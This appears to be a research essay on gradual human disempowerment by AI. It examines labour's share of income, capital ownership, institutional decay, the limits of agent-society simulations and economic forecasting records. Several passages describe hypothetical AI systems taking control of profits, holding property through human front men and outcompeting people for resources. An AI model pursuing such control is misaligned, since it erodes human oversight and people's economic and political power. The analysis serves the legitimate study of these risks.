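People disagree about what real institutions would do once most people's work had lost its value. Trammell and Ho (2026) describe both positions in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. In the pessimistic view, democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution possibly because elites needed healthy, educated workers. Cities and literacy then made it easier for those workers to organise and strike. If elites no longer need workers, they may stop supporting them.

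Trammell and Ho suspect this is too fatalistic. Almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the disabled and especially the elderly. These payments can continue even if taxpayers are selfish. If one rich person evades tax, the others' taxes fund the courts that pursue the evader, and the others keep paying because they would be pursued too if they stopped.

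Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, adds that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. In this view, people can deliberately preserve the political power that used to be a by-product of their work, just as they started going to the gym when their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

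Pensions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Pensioners vote in large numbers, most of them used to work, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. Of these protections, only the vote would remain in a fully automated economy. Even generous payments wouldn't show that people had kept their influence, because a state can provide for people without letting them decide anything.

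Kulveit and colleagues explain how institutions could survive in form and still become the means by which people lose influence. AI-run government could become too complex for citizens to understand or criticise. Protests would achieve less against a state that needed little cooperation from citizens and could predict resistance. Oversight boards might still meet but be unable to control the many systems that carry out policy. Sahoo adds that institutions may remove human judgement for sensible reasons, because it is slower and more expensive than an algorithm. They would then be contributing to the loss of human influence that they are supposed to correct.

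States funded by oil offer a partial test, because they need little tax from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which provide free schools and hospitals. They better illustrate how a state can support its citizens while giving them little political power. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. The comparison suggests that the order of events matters, which fits the paper's advice to pass laws before governments lose their reason to.

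How much leverage taxpayers have now is uncertain. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) contrasts two accounts of why people pay tax. In one, the state invests in the means to force them. In the other, they pay willingly in return for public services and a government they consider legitimate. If the second is right, citizens have more leverage to lose, because a government that ignores them today risks collecting less tax. That risk would shrink if a few AI companies paid most of the tax.

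The rebuilt town includes a small example of an institution that turns against the people it should protect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform, which blocked crimes and judged reports. There were no crimes when this organisation was honest, but when the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own side commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 false reports against innocent agents. A record that each organisation checked for itself stopped the same cheating.

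The experiment shows how poorly these agents responded to cheating, but not that institutions tend to go bad, because the researchers scripted the cheating. The two victimised organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation. Real citizens might have turned to a newspaper or another court, or left. A simulation of gradual disempowerment would need both institutions and citizens capable of using them. Leaving institutions out could exaggerate the loss of power by removing the remedy, or understate it by removing one of its causes.

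### Income from work and income from ownership

Most simulated societies also leave out capital, which is everything productive other than labour, such as machines, buildings and computer chips. This matters because people can lose their wages and still receive income from what they own. Let L be labour's share of all income, and let K be the share of capital income that goes to people because they own the capital. People's share of all income is then

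H = L + (1 − L)K

Suppose that AI reduces labour's share from 0.6 to 0.1. The numbers are invented for illustration:

| Share of capital owned by people | Their share of income when L = 0.6 | Their share of income when L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| K = 0.5 | 80% | 55% |
| K = 0 | 60% | 10% |

Automation doesn't reduce people's combined share of income if they own all the capital, but it reduces that share by 25 percentage points if they own half. The same collapse in wages can therefore be harmless or severe for people as a whole, depending on how much of the capital they own, and most simulations don't include capital ownership.

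A fall in the labor share to 0.1 would take it far below any level on record in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gives the current US figure. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000, and 1947 as the start of the series. The share has therefore fallen by 11 percentage points in about 26 years, and would have to fall by another 43 to reach 10%. Neither source shows how much of the decline is due to AI, and most of those 26 years came before language models.

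Whether labour's share falls that far depends on what AI can do without people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares several cases. If AI remains a tool that needs human users, human work stays scarce and labour keeps a substantial share of income. Labour also keeps a substantial share in the long run if AI can do only some essential tasks alone, because workers move to the remaining tasks and earn more there. Labour's share falls towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. In that case, most income eventually goes to the owners of computer chips and robots, and very little to the owners of the AI software, because software is easy to copy and hardware becomes the bottleneck.

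AI systems might come to own capital. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems control the profits they make, either because companies hand over control to stay competitive or because the systems take it. AI might hold property as a legal person or through human front men. Some lawyers already propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, arguing that trade would give them a reason to keep the peace with people. The formula also applies to a single country. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to a country's residents whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems receive the income. A country that rents all its AI from abroad could therefore have a low K even if no AI owned anything.

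### What simulated economies leave out

Agents in Emergence World spent credits on energy. These credits are closer to a food supply than to capital, because a stock of them doesn't grow or give its holder a say in a business. Simulations of whole economies often have similar limits. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) observes that the world in simulators built on language models is more a setting for the agents than a closed economy, and that prices seldom result from supply and demand.

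Some simulations include capital, but no one in them can gain or lose control of it. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), language models play the households, while the firm that holds the capital follows fixed rules. In the version of *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* where AI agents produce independently, they hold 5% of society's productive resources. This share is an assumption and stays constant for 20 simulated years, so the model can't show AI accumulating capital or people losing it.

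Two simulations are exceptions. *SimCity* (2025) uses language models for households, firms, a central bank and a government, and reproduces several known economic patterns. Its creators say it isn't calibrated to real data and isn't a prediction. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a closed town whose software accounts for all the money, and tracks how unequal wealth is and whether the same agents stay rich over thousands of rounds of decisions. A study of ownership could start from either simulation.

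Most other simulations have no equivalent of K. If simulated citizens can earn money only by working, they lose all their income when AI takes their jobs, as if K were zero, and the researchers will observe a collapse that ownership might have prevented. If the software instead pays all profits to the citizens automatically, K is one by assumption, and the researchers will observe people living comfortably on dividends. Because the design sets K in both cases, neither result is evidence about whether people would keep their property.

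Ownership also distinguishes an AI worker from a human one. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls AI "artificial labour" because it does people's work but its owners can accumulate it like machines. A company can't own or copy its human staff. If it replaces them with AI agents, the income that went to staff goes to whoever owns the agents, and the owner can spend it on more agents. This can't happen in a town where each AI agent is just another resident with a wallet.

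### Would people keep what they own?

People could come to own a small share of the economy even if nobody took anything from them. Growiec and colleagues describe a world in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate capital of their own. If the AI systems' capital grows faster, people's share gradually approaches zero. In another invented example, suppose people own 95% of all capital and theirs grows by 3% a year, while AI systems own the rest and theirs grows by 10%. After 50 years, people would be more than four times as rich but would own only 42% of the total. If people and AI systems then competed for land or energy, the AI systems could outbid people.

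*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares people in such an economy to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, yet became much less important within 100 to 200 years. The essay attributes this partly to a change in what counted as capital. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and most of the gains went to newcomers. An aristocrat could in theory have bought a share in every new business, but that is difficult even today because small investors have little access to start-ups. New technology is also so unpredictable that some of the value it creates goes to whoever happens to be in the right place, rather than to existing owners.

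Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The first is that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, though others replied that this counts only the families that survived and leaves out, for example, the French royal family. The second, more important objection is that aristocrats had to rely on industrialists with interests of their own. If AI systems reliably served their owners, people would in effect have their own loyal industrialists and could keep up with the new forms of capital. So the dispute over ownership depends partly on whether AI systems do what their owners want. The aristocrats also lost out to other people, the industrialists, so K in the formula would have been one throughout.

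For the same reason, a high K doesn't show how most people live. Trammell notes that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no shares. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house gains little value from automation. Trammell expects family wealth to matter even more once nobody can earn a fortune by working. A family that spent its inheritance could never recover, while one that saved it could grow richer for generations. People might therefore own all the capital and receive all the income while most of them depended on a few owners or on the state.

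People's income also doesn't determine how much control they have. Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control they give citizens. A universal basic income gives citizens money but no direct say over the machines that produce it. A state investment fund can vote as a shareholder on their behalf. If citizens own the shares themselves, they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state. The proposal that gives them the most control, which is deliberately extreme, lets each citizen switch off some of the machines, much as workers withhold their labour in a strike. All four could provide the same income, so H would be the same even though citizens' influence would be very different.

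Legal ownership may also conceal a loss of control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents inside corporations with human owners so that someone is liable for what the agents do. One objection is that this would hasten gradual disempowerment by letting AI control much of the economy. The paper replies that AI will become important in the economy anyway, and that owners won't willingly let an AI spend the company's assets on goals of its own. The second point is reassuring only if owners notice when an AI does this. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents apparently didn't notice that they were getting worse bargains, and a shareholder who can't follow an AI's decisions would find it even harder to notice a problem.

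A simulation could help with parts of this dispute if it included firms whose shares citizens and AI agents can buy. Researchers could allow AI agents to own property in some runs and forbid it in others, then measure K and how closely the firms follow their owners' wishes. They could also give some citizens voting shares and others an equal cash payment. A study of inheritance would need a simulation that covers several generations, with citizens who die and leave property to others.

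### Fifteen days and twenty years

Most simulations end long before that. Park and colleagues' agents lived for about two simulated days and Emergence World's for 15. Agentopia followed 100 agents for ten simulated years, but *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* points out that it used coarse time steps and didn't measure prices, wages or wealth. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their runs left little time for reputations, or a vote to expel a criminal, to develop. In one of their studies, eight punishments were followed by no further crime from the same agent, but seven came within two hours of the end, so nobody knows whether the offenders would have reoffended given more time.

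A simple model shows how much a short run can miss. Let h be people's influence over some institution, starting at 1. Each year it changes by

−ah + b(1 − h)

Here a is the rate at which influence erodes, and b is the rate at which people recover what they have lost, for example through elections or lawsuits. If the change is continuous, influence after t years is

h(t) = b/(a + b) + a/(a + b) × e^(−(a + b)t)

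Consider two societies that both lose influence at a rate of a = 0.05. In one, people can't recover any of it, so b = 0. In the other, b = 0.2. These numbers are also invented for illustration:

| Time | Influence without recovery | Influence with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.99795 | 0.99796 |
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 5 years | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 20 years | 0.37 | 0.80 |

After 20 years, people in one society have lost almost two thirds of their influence, while those in the other have lost a fifth and will lose hardly any more. The two societies differ by less than one part in 100,000 after 15 days, because people can recover only influence they have already lost, and at first they have lost almost nothing. Over short periods, the difference grows with the square of time, so a run ten times as long shows a difference about a hundred times as large.

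More runs can't realistically make up for this. Suppose measured influence varied by chance between identical runs with a standard deviation of only 0.05, far less than in the rebuilt town. Researchers would still need over 500 million 15-day runs of each society to have a good chance of telling the two apart.

Short runs can also mislead. In Growiec and colleagues' model, if AI remains a tool, its share of income and the inequality it causes rise at first but later fall back towards their earlier levels. A simulation that stopped during the rise would make the change look lasting. The aristocrats of 1780 could have made the opposite mistake and missed a lasting change, since a few years of early industry would have shown them little sign of decline.

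### Do faster agents solve the problem?

AI agents act much faster than people, so 15 days for them might correspond to years for us if everything in the simulation sped up equally. If both a and b were 487 times as high, the two societies would reach their 20-year results in 15 days, and researchers could easily tell them apart.

Some real processes may well speed up. Trammell gives the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor then puts all new profits into the other country. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade for that country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. At a return of 100%, which might be possible in a fully automated economy, it takes one year. Governments would then have far less time to agree on a common tax.

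But elections would still come every few years, and people would still need time to notice a problem, organise and win a court case. If AI speeds up the loss of influence but not the recovery, people end up with less influence, as well as losing it faster. In the example with recovery, influence eventually settles at b/(a + b), or 80%. If the loss becomes ten times as fast while recovery stays the same, it settles at 0.2/0.7, or 29%. A simulation therefore has to study the speed of AI agents too. Sahoo argues that institutions remove human judgement because it can't keep up, so that argument also depends on speed.

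Simulated citizens make this harder to see because they usually run on the same kind of model as the AI agents, and so read, deliberate and organise at the same speed. In such a simulation, both rates rise together and influence settles at 80% again. The researchers might conclude that people can cope with AI, when they had only shown that citizens who act as quickly as the agents can.

Speeding up the rules can also distort a simulation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues made time-based rules five times as fast to fit their shorter runs, but each agent still took one turn per simulated hour, so a full charge of energy lasted six turns instead of 30. In their first study, many agents died because they forgot to recharge, even though they had credits to pay for it. This had also happened in Emergence World, so the faster rules may not have been the cause, but they left agents fewer chances to correct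 a mistake. The researchers later added an automatic recharge.

Researchers could instead simulate only the important moments, such as 20 annual budgets and five elections, which would cover 20 years at a reasonable cost. But much of gradual disempowerment would happen between those moments, as officials lose the habit of checking an AI's work or young people grow up without learning to do it. The researchers would have to decide how much skill officials lose between budgets, and that decision would largely determine the result, as it did in Sahoo's equation.

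The difference in speed itself is easier to test. Researchers could let AI agents take one, ten or a hundred turns for every turn a citizen takes, and hold elections after a fixed number of citizens' turns. If citizens kept their influence at equal speeds but lost it when the agents were ten times as fast, the agents' speed would be a cause of the loss, and a simulation in which everyone moves at the same pace would not have shown it.

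## Can small agent societies forecast where a real society is heading?

If simulated citizens lost influence to much faster AI agents, researchers still would not know whether people in any real country will lose influence, how much, or by when. Economists and systems scientists have been comparing simulated economies with real ones since the 1970s, and their record gives some idea of what a small agent society would have to achieve to forecast such a loss.

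### What a forecast has to state

A single run with no date can serve as an existence proof, but a forecast has to name a quantity, the direction and size of its change, and a date, so that people can check it later. For example, "Labour's share of US income will be below 48% in the second quarter of 2031" is a forecast, while "AI will weaken workers" is too vague to check. Researchers also have to score the forecast on data they did not use to build the model, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any historical data.

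A useful forecast must also beat a simple baseline. Labour's share of US income has fallen by about 0.42 percentage points a year since early 2000. If it keeps falling at that rate from its latest figure of 52.8%, it will reach 50.7% in 2031. A simulation that correctly forecast 50.5% would add almost nothing to this extrapolation.

Forecasters are rarely certain, so they often give probabilities. Yong Suk Lee's *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) recommends scoring these with measures such as the Brier score:

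score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a 90% chance of labour's share falling below 48% scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Confident mistakes score worst, but it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. A simulation that produces a single forecast for 2050 is nearly impossible to judge in time to be useful.

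A conditional projection is a claim about what will happen if certain assumptions hold, for example that labour's share will fall below 48% if AI can do every essential task by 2029. If AI can't do so by then, the projection is neither right nor wrong. Almost every result from an agent society is a conditional projection, because the designers choose the rules, the agents and the starting conditions. To turn such a result into a forecast, someone has to estimate how likely those conditions are. If people lose their influence in 80% of runs, but the conditions have a 10% chance of arising, that scenario adds eight percentage points to the probability of a real loss.

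### Every person and firm in Austria

*Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces simulations of whole economies based on real data back to a 1974 model by Bergmann, which could match US statistics for 1967 to 1970. The review describes a recent model of Austria as the most influential so far. That model, presented in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023), has one agent for each of the country's 8.8 million inhabitants and more than half a million businesses. The agents follow simple written rules and don't use language models.

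The team took most of the model's settings from 13 tables published by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. These included the census, counts of firms in 62 industries, government accounts, and input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. In every simulated quarter, firms estimate how fast the economy will grow, borrow, hire, produce and sell. Poledna and colleagues started the model from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each for up to three years, and averaged the results. They compared its errors with those of standard models:

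| Model | Typical GDP error after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of eight linked series (VAR) | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| The same series with their long-run relationships (VECM) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Theory-based model of the kind central banks use (DSGE) | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Growth extrapolated from its own last value (AR) | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Simulated Austria | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The simulation's three-year error is half that of the VAR, but no smaller than that of the AR model, which is a single line of arithmetic. Few of the differences are statistically significant, so Poledna and colleagues claim only that their model can compete with standard ones. This was still an achievement, since they knew of no earlier agent-based model that could. But the simulation may match the AR model partly because its firms use a very similar rule to guess how fast the economy will grow.

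The team also ran the model with the actual later figures for exports, imports and government spending. The three-year forecast error dropped from about 3.0% to 1.3%, and the other models' GDP forecasts improved too. More than half of the error therefore came from not knowing what would happen outside the modelled part of the economy. Anyone simulating gradual disempowerment would have a similar problem, since they would need to know how fast AI will improve and what governments will do about it.

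Even the main test was easier than real forecasting. Poledna and colleagues used the final, revised versions of all statistics, and Austria's input–output tables come out four to five years late, so nobody could have made the model's 2010 forecasts in 2010. The model's accuracy also varied by industry. For real estate, its three-year error was almost four times that of a statistical model. The team attributes this to how national accountants estimate rents, which the model does not simulate.

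Later work has extended the method to more countries. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports smaller errors than the original model in tests on 38 countries, although every model it compared failed to predict Austrian investment well between 2015 and 2018. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, Jaraiz (2026) tests how little data such a model needs. This version has about 2,000 simulated workers, runs on a desktop computer and takes almost all its data from one input–output table. In the five years that Jaraiz classes as free of crisis, its forecasts of Austrian growth missed by 0.42 percentage points on average, compared with 0.48 for the best professional forecaster. Its average error over all nine years was 1.22 points, which implies about 2.2 points in the other four. Its forecasts for Germany were too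 high by 3.7 points on average.

Jaraiz acknowledges that the model matches professional forecasters only in years when the economy follows the path that the model's structure implies. Nobody knows in advance which years those will be. Jaraiz also drops runs that end in runaway inflation or mass bankruptcy and averages the rest. That may be sensible for forecasting ordinary growth, but a similar filter in a simulation of disempowerment could remove the outcome researchers want to predict.

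A forecast of gradual disempowerment would have to anticipate a break with the past. *Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) presents the most encouraging result on this, a model of the euro area that predicts the start of the 2008 recession without any outside shock. But Hommes and Poledna built the model long after that recession, so they could choose its parts knowing what it had to explain. Correctly predicting a crisis before it happened would be much stronger evidence.

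### Fifty years of *The Limits to Growth*

World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, is closer to gradual disempowerment in subject and time scale. It simulates population, industry, food, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, and most of its scenarios end in decline. These scenarios can now be compared with half a century of data. Turner made such comparisons in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that the world was closest to the "business as usual" scenario, which ends in collapse.

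Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the comparison with a 2004 version of the model, a fourth scenario and ten variables. A scenario counted as a closest fit for a variable if none matched the data better and it came close enough in both level and rate of change. Ties counted for every scenario involved, and two variables had no good match:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome this century | Closest fits |
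|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same, plus new values and policies from 2002 | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

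The two scenarios that fit best barely differ before 2020, but one ends in collapse and the other in a fairly soft landing. Herrington concludes that the data don't show which to expect. Even the stabilized world scenario matched much of the data, although it assumes that from 2002 people wanted small families, had perfect birth control and deliberately limited industrial output, none of which happened worldwide. Its figure for human welfare was within 1% of the real one, and its population was 11% too low. Fitting past data is therefore weak evidence for a scenario when competing scenarios fit the same data. Early data would also have failed to distinguish the two invented societies, which looked identical after 15 days but very different after 20 years.

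Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used an algorithm to adjust 35 of the model's settings so that it fit eight series of real data as closely as possible. The total error fell by 18% compared with business as usual, and the new version still ends in collapse, beginning between 2024 and 2030. But they measured the improvement on the same data they had used to choose the settings, so it isn't a test of the model's forecasts. Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The share of people who take part in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, which probably helps explain why pollution peaks about 50 years later.

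A fairer test would fit the settings to data up to 2000 and score the model on the next two decades. Even a good score would be weak evidence about the collapse itself. Nebel and colleagues warn that the model's connections are "only valid for the rising edge", because people would reorganise their economies and societies once a collapse began. The same limit applies to a model of disempowerment fitted to years in which most people still have jobs and votes that matter.

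### Simulated workers

Language models could help with this problem in principle. Researchers can place agents in a future that no data set covers and watch how they react, instead of assuming that old relationships will continue. Yong Suk Lee describes several attempts to do this for labour markets. Chopra and colleagues simulated whether 8.4 million New Yorkers would choose to work, and checked the totals against census and labour statistics. Karten and colleagues let a planning agent design taxes for simulated workers whose characteristics matched the census. Lee reports no test of either simulation against events that happened after it was built, and thinks the method is most useful for now for generating hypotheses and looking for weaknesses in them.

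Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?*, applied the method to AI. They simulated 1,000 Chinese workers for five rounds, each representing a year. At the start, the workers' ages, occupations and wages closely matched official statistics. A language model then decided whether each employed worker would learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or leave work, and fixed rules determined what happened to their pay. Workers who successfully learned new skills earned 21% more, for example. The main result was the average pay of the top tenth divided by that of the bottom tenth. It began at 5.27 in the main run, and after five rounds its average over 30 repeated runs was:

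| Who makes the workers' decisions | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | 7.31 | 6.40 |
| Random choice | 5.68 | 5.77 |

If the repeated runs also began near 5.27, more than half of the increase under the language model happened without AI in the simulated economy. When workers chose at random, AI made no clear difference. The choice of language model mattered more than AI did. In single runs with AI, the final ratio ranged from 7.66 with one model to 9.82 with another, a gap more than twice the average effect of AI. Wages became more unequal with all four models, but these results can't show how unequal Chinese wages will be in 2030.

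Hu and colleagues present their results as evidence about a mechanism, not as validated forecasts. Their simulation has no employers who decide how many people to hire, and the number of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI falls from 180 to 1 in five years. The close match with official statistics at the start shows that they described today's workers accurately, but it doesn't test their predictions of how those workers will change. They could easily test these by publishing the simulated figures for each coming year and comparing them with real wages as China releases the data. A natural baseline would be a forecast that the pay ratio stays the same.

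The only clean way to test a forecast from an agent society may be to wait for new data. Forecasters usually check a method by pretending that it is, say, 2015 and predicting 2020. But a language model trained in 2025 has text about 2020 in its training data, including the pandemic, so it could reproduce what happened without predicting anything. Telling agents that the year is 2015 doesn't remove that knowledge. Researchers could use older models trained before the events, but those would be worse at simulating a worker.

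### When people react to policies and forecasts

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that a relationship found in past data may break down when a government acts on it, because people change their behaviour in response to the new policy. This is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose a bank has never been robbed because its armed guards deter robbers. If the bank concluded from its records that the guards were unnecessary and dismissed them, robbers would reconsider.

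The Chinese simulation may contain an example. Hu and colleagues tested a subsidy for training in AI skills, and at least 93% of eligible workers took it in every round. Each worker who succeeded still earned 21% more, a figure taken from a study of real workers with AI skills when those skills were fairly scarce. If a government trained millions of people, employers would probably not keep paying the same premium, so the simulation may overstate how much the subsidy raises pay. Language-model employers that set wages themselves might lower the premium, but researchers would need to compare them with real employers to tell whether they had lowered it by the right amount.

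Forecasts can change behaviour too. In the Austrian model, firms that expect growth produce more, so under some conditions expecting growth is enough to cause it. A forecast of disempowerment might come true in the same way if it persuaded companies to automate before their rivals did, or citizens to stop voting. It could also prevent the loss it predicted by prompting a government to pass protective laws. The forecast would then look wrong, and researchers could not easily tell whether it had been a successful warning or a false alarm.

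Some people who think about the long-term effects of AI doubt that gradual disempowerment will happen, because they expect people to see it coming and stop it, especially if they have advanced AI to advise them. But so far many people, including many who work on AI safety, do not seem to see it coming. More importantly, foresight may not be enough. A company may understand that mass automation will leave its customers without wages, but its own employees are a tiny fraction of those customers, so it gains by replacing them whatever other companies do. Only an agreement or a law could change that, and each company and country has a reason to let the others go first.

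Environmental policy gives some support to both sides. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In 1973, the economist Robert Solow argued against *The Limits to Growth* that rising prices would lead the public to demand higher taxes on scarce resources. But Herrington replies that this has not happened, and that taxes do not fully reflect the social costs of pollution and resource depletion anywhere. People seem more likely to act on a warning when acting is cheap, and giving up the profits from AI might be very expensive.

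An agent society could test part of this disagreement. Researchers could run pairs of identical towns and show the citizens of one town in each pair a forecast that they will lose control of the budget within five years. If the warned citizens kept no more influence than the others, foresight alone would not have been enough to protect their influence in that setting. The experiment would still depend on the agents responding to bad news as people do.

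### When the AI itself changes

A forecast for the 2030s also has to account for AI systems that do not exist yet. An agent society usually runs on the same models throughout. Akkil and colleagues' suggestion that the first days of an Emergence World town predict its later ones can hold only while the town runs on the same models. Real companies replace their models at least every year or so, and Yong Suk Lee notes that AI affects a wider range of tasks as systems improve. A relationship between AI and jobs observed with one generation of models may therefore change with the next.

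New models may also behave differently in ways that have little to do with ability. Switching between existing models changed the wage gap in Hu and colleagues' simulation and made peaceful towns violent in Emergence World. Some findings hold across model generations, such as the high prices that Fish and colleagues first found with GPT-4 and later with GPT-5.2. Researchers could find out how common this is by running one society on a series of models from 2023 onwards and testing whether results from the earlier models predict those from the latest. Researchers who can't predict how a new model will behave in a town they built themselves are unlikely to predict how it will behave in a real country.

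Better methods can make the uncertainty clearer. Lee suggests updating forecasts as new data arrive and giving ranges whose width reflects past errors. Lee also proposes competitions in which labour-market specialists choose the outcomes and teams predict them from the same data. A team using an agent society could compete against teams using ordinary statistical models, which would show whether the agents improved the predictions.

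### What to measure in the real world

For disempowerment, such a competition would need outcomes that someone measures. Labour's share of income is the easiest to use, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter. Statisticians revise such figures for years, so forecasters should specify which version they are predicting. But a further fall in labour's share would not by itself be evidence of disempowerment by AI, since people might still own the machines and control the government, and AI might not be the cause.

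The number of decisions that people delegate to AI relates more directly to the hypothesis but is harder to count. Moon and Boudreaux's 2026 proposal to track which groups can settle a matter would work for a committee with known members and voting rules, but most delegation is less visible. Lee points out that companies keep much of their data on AI use private and record it inconsistently. The organisers of the village in California ran the system themselves, so they could report that agents had divided $10,000 among local projects. A town council could publish similar figures. It could also publish the share of AI drafts that its officials amend, since people who regularly correct an AI's work have not lost control of it.

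The most direct measure is how much policy responds to what voters want, which researchers can estimate by comparing opinion surveys with what governments later do. To use invented numbers, suppose that a ten-point rise in support for a policy today makes a government four percentage points more likely to adopt it. Researchers might then forecast that by 2035 the same rise will add less than two points. Real estimates would be uncertain because governments decide on few policies each year and many other things influence those decisions.

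AI could also make this measure misleading. If governments or companies used AI to shape what people believe, voters might come to want whatever the government was already planning. Opinion and policy would then match more closely even though voters had less influence. Researchers would have to record whether opinion or policy changed first, and ideally look at cases where opinion shifted for a reason unrelated to this influence, such as a natural disaster.

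Any one of these measures could change for reasons other than gradual disempowerment. A more specific test is possible if Kulveit and colleagues are right about taxes, because responsiveness should then fall as a government's revenue shifts from wages to AI companies. Countries will probably make that shift at different speeds, so researchers could publish a forecast for each country now, alongside a baseline that assumes no change in responsiveness. There would be some reason to trust an agent society as a forecasting tool if it correctly predicted which countries changed first and by how much.
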